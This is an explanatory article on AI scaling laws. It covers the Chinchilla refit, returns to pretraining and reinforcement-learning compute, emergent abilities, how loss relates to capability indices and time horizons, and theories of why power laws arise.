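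The published numbers also contain mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots on a published chart. DeepMind's formula fitted these results badly. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set, and DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting. The reported precision was also implausible, since it would have required about 600,000 training runs. Refitting the formula to the recovered results gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$.

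The re-fit supports DeepMind's main advice. Its optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's and consistent with the first two methods, whereas the published formula implies about 70. Under the re-fit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 and the hundredfold larger run's is 1.89, a drop of about 0.09.

The floor is much less certain. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger run, slightly below 1.82, the re-fit's value for perfect prediction. Nobody has measured the floor, so its value comes from extending a curve to where it would flatten out, and a small change in the curve changes the estimate a lot. We therefore can't use these formulas to say how close a model is to predicting text as well as possible.

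The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also optimal only for training compute. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. According to the re-fit, halving Chinchilla's parameters and doubling its tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.005, and each answer would take half as much compute. A company that expects to serve billions of answers should therefore train a smaller model for longer than the ratio implies.

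### Reliable progress at a rising price

These curves appeal to developers because they make training a large model less risky financially. A company can train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model that costs a thousand times as much before paying for it.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines how much compute it takes to reduce the loss. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With OpenAI's compute exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow anywhere near that fast. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most areas of life, people would expect such an increase in resources to bring a visible improvement.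 He calls this scaling poor but predictable.

The blog post *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* objects to how people use the phrase "diminishing returns". Returns to scaling have always diminished, so reporting this as news should mean that results are worse than the known power law predicts. The distinction is useful because a disappointing new model may still perform as the power law predicted.

Ord's twentieth power makes the returns look worse than they are, though, because it measures progress towards a loss of zero, which even a perfect predictor could not reach. In the worked example above, a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by only 6% but halves the distance to the floor. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the results for Chinchilla and another model family, Farseer, and found that this distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute.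 Halving the distance therefore takes 64 times the compute, whereas halving the loss itself takes about a million times under Ord's power. The distance measure is also subject to the uncertainty about the floor, and on either measure each further halving multiplies the compute needed by a constant large factor.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a lower loss. Ord thinks the early enthusiasts were right to be impressed, because training runs in 2020 were so cheap that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger, and because a model's value might rise much faster than its accuracy. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled each year. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue and thinks the revenue more likely paid for the compute.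 Both explanations could be true, and a few years of similar growth aren't enough to tell them apart.

A machine that tried to improve itself only by paying for a bigger training run would face the same prices as a company does.

### When the line stops applying

A scaling law describes one recipe over the range in which it has been tested. The recipe includes the architecture, the kind of text, how that text is split into tokens, the training method and careful tuning at every size. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

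Liu and Gore argue that changes to architecture and data affect the constants $A$ and $B$ but leave both exponents at one third, for reasons covered in the section on theory. Their results are consistent with the Baidu finding that better designs lower the line without changing its slope. The exponents from the Chinchilla data, between 0.28 and 0.37, are also fairly close to a third. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents before fitting and left out models with too little training. Their good fits therefore show that one third is compatible with the data, but don't rule out other values or a future architecture with a steeper line.

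Poor tuning can make scaling seem to have reached a limit. When Hestness and colleagues trained word models on a tenth of their largest data set, the error began to drift above the trend line. Larger batches and a higher learning rate then closed much of the gap. The learning-rate problem in OpenAI's work was harder to notice because the results still formed straight lines, but those lines led to the wrong advice. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that scaling has stopped working until researchers have ruled out a mistake in the training.

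A shortage of data is harder to fix. The formula treats every token as new, and DeepMind expected its results to hold only when a model trains on each piece of text at most once. By DeepMind's second method, a network with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 292 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was already trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, though most of its other sources were far larger.

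OpenAI's team had foreseen a related problem in 2020. If developers followed its advice, training data would grow so slowly with compute that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The team estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations by Ord's figures, and the loss of OpenAI's models has continued to fall since. The conjecture probably failed in part because developers stopped following the advice and used much more text.

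Researchers have not settled how far reused text can replace new text. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps matters more than the number of different tokens, so developers could repeat their data once it is good and varied enough. Ord expects pretraining to play a smaller role because high-quality text is scarce. Scientists who train networks on rare events often cannot collect more data. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) suggest that physicists in this position build known laws or symmetries into the network, which changes its design rather than its scale.

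### Scaling reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually track the share of problems that a model solves. This pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a power law with no upper limit doesn't suit it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted better:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

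Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $s$ sets the steepness. The paper's best recipe had a steepness of about 2 in one comparison. A run with that steepness has made 80% of its possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training. In their longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

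Details of the training recipe affected the performance ceiling as well as the speed of improvement. At one stage, computing the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer reasoning slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling. Some methods that led early in training fell behind later, so a developer who relied only on short runs could choose the wrong one. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

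Researchers can predict much less here than for pretraining. The successful forecasts reached only two to three times the compute used to fit the curve, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The curve also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The researchers could not predict how the ceiling would change with a larger network or more varied tasks, which is what a company planning its next model most needs to know.

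More recent experiments suggest that the accuracy of forecasts depends on the subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems, and one version on coding problems too. They fitted S-shaped curves and straight lines against the logarithm of compute, then checked the resulting forecasts against later stages of training. Their accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of test.

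They also examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If a model can already solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, training may only make the successful method more common. So they compared success on a single attempt with success on at least one of 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, training mostly raised single-attempt success but lowered success across 1,024 attempts, meaning that the model became more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success across 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

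The results for the written solutions were mixed in the same way. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer distinct methods per question than the original (2.66 against 3.24). Yet about 13% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these methods might have appeared in a larger sample, so 13% is an upper limit on the share of answers that used a new method.

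### More training or longer answers

Developers can also spend more compute while a model is answering. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this with reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, using a hundred times as much compute while answering raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, both trends are roughly straight lines, and the one for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with this estimate, since the score rose from 26% to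 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Those steady gains over four orders of magnitude look different from the curves of Khatri and colleagues, which flatten much sooner. OpenAI may have added new tasks and changed its recipe along the way, so that its chart joins several curves, or its runs may have followed a much less steep curve. OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equal costs in July 2025. Ord estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times as much reinforcement learning,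 which no company could pay for. He calls this figure an educated guess, and he got it by multiplying several rough ratios from different kinds of model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's argument but notes that there is little data on reinforcement learning. It also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If so, the high price of long answers applies mainly to the newest abilities, and customers who can wait will pay much less.

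Training can also teach a model to make productive use of longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it probably derives. At equal length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times as long. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, the extra length adds to the cost of every question.

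Making many separate attempts is another way to use compute to answer questions, but the BoxNet results show its limits. If the original Qwen model's chance of success had been 3.8% on every puzzle, 1,024 independent attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. They solved only 34%, so the model must have had little or no chance of solving most of the puzzles. Extra attempts also help only when something can pick out the correct one, such as a program that checks the answer.

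In February 2026 Ord predicted that added compute would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 (Tremlett and Ord). It is too early to tell whether the slowdown will begin then. He thought that the gains from pretraining were already shrinking, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026. Better methods may account for much of that. He also allowed that a new way of using compute could take over when the current ones stop producing gains, as reinforcement learning took over from pretraining.

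## From lower prediction error to new abilities

Developers can estimate a model's prediction error on text, called its loss, before they train it. Their customers care more about whether the model can find the bug in a program or the mistake in a contract, and nobody can tell that from the loss. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much harder abilities are to predict than loss.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

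*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance, and only PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better. Anyone who had tested only GPT-3 and Chinchilla could reasonably have concluded that models of this kind would never learn the task.

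Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two kinds of scoring. One gives a point only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first in a multiple-choice question.

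A simple example reproduces the effect. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and has the same independent chance of success at each, its chance of finishing the task is its chance of success at one step raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Success at the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

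Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% hardly changes the right-hand column, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. Tests with few tasks exaggerate the jump further. A model that gets 60% of steps right finishes about one task in 165, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

Schaeffer's team checked this on GPT-3. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, by counting how many tokens of an answer were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. When they used more test problems, the small models turned out to be slightly better than chance. The team also deliberately produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six of their tasks, small models had been getting better at predicting the correct answers while their scores were still at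 chance.

So the scoring explains the shape of many of the curves, but the jumps still matter because people often need the whole task done. A program that crashes partway through is of little use, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a proof takes 200 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete it in about 2% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it in about 82%. Errors matter less in real work, where a model can check its steps and go back. Even so, a small gain in reliability can take a model from never proving anything new to doing so often.

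The argument also isn't enough to predict when a task will become feasible. For that, a researcher has to know the task's steps and how quickly success at each one rises with compute. This is easy enough for adding long numbers, but nobody knows the steps for an open problem in mathematics until somebody has solved it.

Some thresholds seem to remain even when tests give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares pretrained models of several sizes on English and Chinese tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed, and this threshold also appeared with measures that reward near misses. The 2.2 figure applies only to the text used in that study, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's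 figures. The researchers concluded that models with a lower loss may have abilities that models with a higher loss show no sign of.

### Scores that fall as models grow

In a multiple-choice test, the model's pick depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and a tempting wrong answer 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model has a lower loss on this question because it gives the right answer a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer an even higher one.

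On some tasks, larger models consistently do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better*, offered prizes for such tasks and collected 11 data sets. In one, a model must finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, for example by ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder" anyway, because they are better at predicting ordinary text, in which "fonder" nearly always comes next.

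Another of these tasks describes a bet and its result, and asks whether taking the bet was a good decision. In the worked examples that come first, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The test question then has a good bet that loses or a bad one that wins, and larger models tended to judge the bet by its result. Scores fell as models grew, until GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found similar reversals in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. They tested PaLM, which had five times as much training compute as the largest models in the contest, on all 11 data sets. Only four still showed falling scores, while on six the scores had fallen and then risen again. Falling scores are therefore no more reliable than flat ones for predicting how larger models will do.

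*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed published results to find how often task scores, after a simple transformation, followed a straight line as loss fell. They did so in 39% of cases. In the rest, scores jumped, fell, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the pattern. The 39% depends on which tasks and models earlier researchers had published, and small models produce noisy scores, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in principle. It is still a low success rate for a method that companies might use to plan a large training run.

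Forecasters can predict abilities successfully if they choose the measure carefully. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate on each problem instead of counting solved problems. That average can improve steadily while the success rates are still tiny, which avoids the problem shown in the ten-step table. The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, where an ability that smaller models lacked would have been most likely to appear.

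### OpenAI's losses and what its models could do

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, each measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. People already knew what most of these models could do, so they could compare the models' abilities with their losses.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at about this level |
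|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.90 to 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4, then o1) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Advances in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The last two loss levels come from overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss keeps falling as fast as it has since early 2026, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

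GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and the model that made advances in mathematics gave it 47%. Nobody would guess from this small difference that GPT-4 could write a passable essay while the later model could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians.

Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss is true of the table above. People noticed the abilities in its last column after the models existed, rather than deriving them from a loss.

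Averaging is a large part of the reason. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and a model raises the probability of the correct token in those places from 0.01 to 0.9. The model now nearly always succeeds where it used to nearly always fail, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0045. Between GPT-4 and the mathematics results, the loss fell by 0.15, more than 30 times as much. Some of that fall probably came from abilities of this kind and some from better guesses at variable names in code, but the average doesn't show how much came from each.

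OpenAI's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to test, since it gives a level without naming an ability. In effect, it predicts that the next fall in loss will bring something as important as the earlier ones did. This has some support, because loss has tracked usefulness for several years, and Raschka calls it fascinating how well it still does. Knowing roughly when to look for new abilities may be useful even to people who can't say what those abilities will be. But three levels, all from one company and all matched to abilities in hindsight, are weak support for a fourth.

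The measurements are also open to doubt. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of code, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Recent models train more heavily on code, so they could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at other things. Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests this problem is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured losses for models whose parameters anyone can download, using code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on OpenAI's models.

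### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, but o3 scores much higher on benchmarks, which is a problem for using loss as a measure of ability. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, and o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1. (Lorica reported slightly different scores, 127 and 149.) The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2. OpenAI's models therefore gained fewer than three points in the 14 months before GPT-4o and about 18 in the 11 months after it.

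The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) similarly compares GPT-4o and o1. Both had losses near 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan attributes gaps like this to reinforcement learning. He wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This fits OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which reported gains for o1 from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. OpenAI also found that written-out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

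OpenAI has not said exactly how GPT-4o and o3 are related, so some of the gap between them could have another cause. Differences in pretraining can't explain the gaps within two pairs of Chinese models, because in each pair the developer trained both models from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-R1, which came out less than a month later and was trained with much more reinforcement learning, scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model. The version that answers directly scores 139.0, and the one that reasons first scores 144.8.

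Models with similar losses can also have a larger gap in scores than GPT-4o and o3. thezvi reads the chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much of recent progress happens without any change in loss. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace remained at a fixed loss, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%.

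The sample is only nineteen models, and the split may be different at the companies with the strongest closed models. The release date also stands in for everything that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, longer answers and better data for the later stages of training. The two halves don't simply add up, because a model with a lower loss may gain more from the same reinforcement learning if pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training teaches it to use. Still, the result suggests that loss leaves out roughly half of what made open models better, and that an agreement to cap loss would not restrict that half.

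Ivanov also mentions the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but a company that had promised to keep its models' loss above some level might find a more practical way to raise loss without reducing capability.

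### The missing unit

All these comparisons use points on an index, and it is hard to say what a point represents. Nobody has a theory of capability that makes equal steps on the index equal gains, as the theory behind a thermometer does for the steps from 10 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 30. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is no single, objective measure of long-term improvement in AI.

Its index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

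$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. With $a = 1$, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. These steps are equal because of the curve chosen, and a different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two numbers are arbitrary, their ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

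Time horizons look more natural because they are measured in hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original method, the human time for a task is the average over successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

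Even a perfect measurement of a model's horizon wouldn't be enough to determine how fast its ability is growing. For example, a model's horizon could double every six months, and its odds of success at a task could equal its horizon divided by the task's length.

| Months | Horizon in hours | Hours gained | Doublings so far | Success at four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0 | 20% |
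| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 80% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and speeds up and then slows down when measured on the four-hour tasks. All three columns describe the same machine and rank its versions in the same order, but they show different amounts of improvement between versions, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the column used. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons when analysing them because that puts progress on a roughly straight line. This is convenient for statistics, but it means that an exponential rise in hours counts as steady progress.

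The better column to use may depend on the purpose. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the chance of a mistake to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. We can describe this as doubling the length of the work or as removing half a percentage point of error. The length may matter more to an employer, but the error rate may matter at least as much for a theory of intelligence.

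Changing the units doesn't remove an abrupt change in the pace of progress. If the pace suddenly doubles on some date, the slope just after that date is still twice the slope just before under every smooth rescaling of the axis. (If $x$ is the old measure and $f(x)$ the new one, the new slope is $f'(x)$ times the old slope, and $f'(x)$ is the same on both sides of the break.) But the right choice of axis can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

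Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes the best-known claim of faster progress. It found that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October of that year. If both measured the same ability in different units, the accelerations should have had the same date and size. Either the data are too noisy to locate the change precisely, or the two measures track somewhat different abilities. Both explanations are plausible. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have also advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for other models, which suggests that there was a real change in 2024, though its size is uncertain.

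The trend in the best score can also mislead, because it combines models from different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the companies and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did by about the same amount in late 2025. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, rather than the leading edge of the field speeding up twice.

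The newest models are also getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the abilities that matter most to AI research. One likely reason is that measuring a horizon of several weeks requires paying skilled people to work on the same tasks for that long.

The units can't explain what happened in 2026, however. OpenAI's loss broke sharply downwards early in the year, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that time. If capability depended smoothly on loss alone, both indices would show the break, whatever their scale. Techkoll reports that METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of long answers while their losses were nearly flat, and mostly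 in prediction since then, so that overall capability kept rising at about the same pace. This hypothesis fits the pairs of models with equal loss, but METR published it as a research note, which got less review than its reports do. One could test it by holding the length of the answers fixed and checking whether the 2026 break appears.

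## Theories of why scaling works

A scaling law describes how loss falls with scale but doesn't explain why. A theory should explain why loss follows a power law rather than, for example, an exponential curve, and why the exponents for language are so small. It should also explain why better designs usually lower the line on a log-log plot without making it steeper.

Most theories attribute the power law either to the data or to how networks store and learn things. In the second case, it would appear even if the data contained no power law. Lavie and colleagues call the data-based view a leading hypothesis but treat the question as open. The answer affects how much a redesign could achieve. A new network design might make the scaling line steeper if the network determines its slope, but may only lower the line if the data does.

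### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

The oldest of these theories is geometric. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of faces fill only a tiny part of that space. A much shorter list of numbers, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, might describe each one well enough. If so, the photographs lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network first maps its data onto a manifold with $d$ dimensions and then uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small cells.

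The exponent follows from the size of the cells. If each side has length $s$, filling the manifold takes about $N = s^{-d}$ cells, roughly one for each parameter. Inside each cell, many common networks approximate the true function by a flat surface, so the error grows as $s^2$. The usual loss measures grow as the square of that error, which gives

$$L \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

Doubling the parameters halves the loss with four dimensions but cuts it by only about 5% with 50, where the exponent is 0.08. Small exponents therefore mean that the data vary in many independent ways. The account also explains why the lines are so long, since halving the side of every cell takes $2^d$ times as many parameters.

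Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data. They created random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated $d$ separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a student's last layer, and it matched the exponents closely. The match was worse for language, where OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions but the measured number was at least 90. The theory allows for this, because loss can fall faster than the formula predicts when the function has a simple structure, but this also makes the theory hard to refute. The gap is wider with the refitted Chinchilla formula, whose exponent of 0.35 implies only 11 dimensions.

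Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to the amount of data. With $D$ training examples, the typical distance from a new point to its nearest known neighbour shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. In image classification, they found that merging the categories into broader ones left the scaling exponent unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed it a lot. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. But on standard image collections, the link between the exponent and the measured dimension $d$ was unclear.

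Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, doubt that the account applies to text, because tokens are discrete and don't obviously lie on a smooth surface. A network does turn tokens into continuous quantities internally, and Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension there. But that dimension then depends partly on the network, which weakens the claim that the data alone set the slope.

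### Skills in order of frequency

A second data-based account suits text better. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers, which a network either has or lacks. Some pieces help with prediction far more often than others, and a network learns the most useful ones first.

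A power law follows in a few lines. Number the skills from the most to the least frequently useful, and suppose that skill $k$ helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still loses out on the tokens that need the others, so its excess loss, meaning its loss above the floor, is proportional to

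$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the excess loss falls as $N^{-a}$. If a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens satisfies $D \cdot n^{-(1+a)} = \text{constant}$, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$ and the excess loss falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$.

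The account is attractive because it explains both sudden abilities and smooth loss. Each skill is learned abruptly, but the loss averaged over thousands of skills falls smoothly. Michaud's team built a data set made up of many separate skills. Each problem had 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 tasks. Each task was to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The tasks' frequencies followed a power law with $a = 0.4$. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, each one suddenly, while the average loss fell along a power law. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works on data with this structure, but does not show whether language has the same structure.

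The evidence from language is much weaker. The researchers examined Pythia, an open family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. On a few tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but they acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to count skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that depended on the same parameters in similar ways. One group, for example, consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank, with a slope of about 1.24. Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083 implied a slope of 1.083, and the researchers considered the two compatible because they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

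That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because only the part of the slope above 1 determines how fast loss falls. A slope of 1.24 implies a scaling exponent of 0.24, about three times the observed one. With that exponent, ten times the parameters would cut the excess loss by 42% instead of 17%. The measurement's uncertainty of 0.2 is nearly as large as the implied exponent, so the result could hardly have contradicted the theory. Barkeshli and colleagues later refitted the Pythia losses with a floor above zero and found an exponent nearly twice as large. That brings the observed exponent closer to the implied one but doesn't make the measurement more precise.

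Comparing the exponents is a better test, because it doesn't require identifying the skills. If the exponent for parameters is $a$, the theory predicts an exponent of $a/(1+a)$ for data, which is always smaller. Chinchilla's published parameter exponent is 0.34, so the data exponent should be 0.25, and DeepMind reported 0.28. But the refitted exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and the theory doesn't allow the data exponent to be larger. Both fits use the same training runs, so whether the theory passes depends on which fit we trust.

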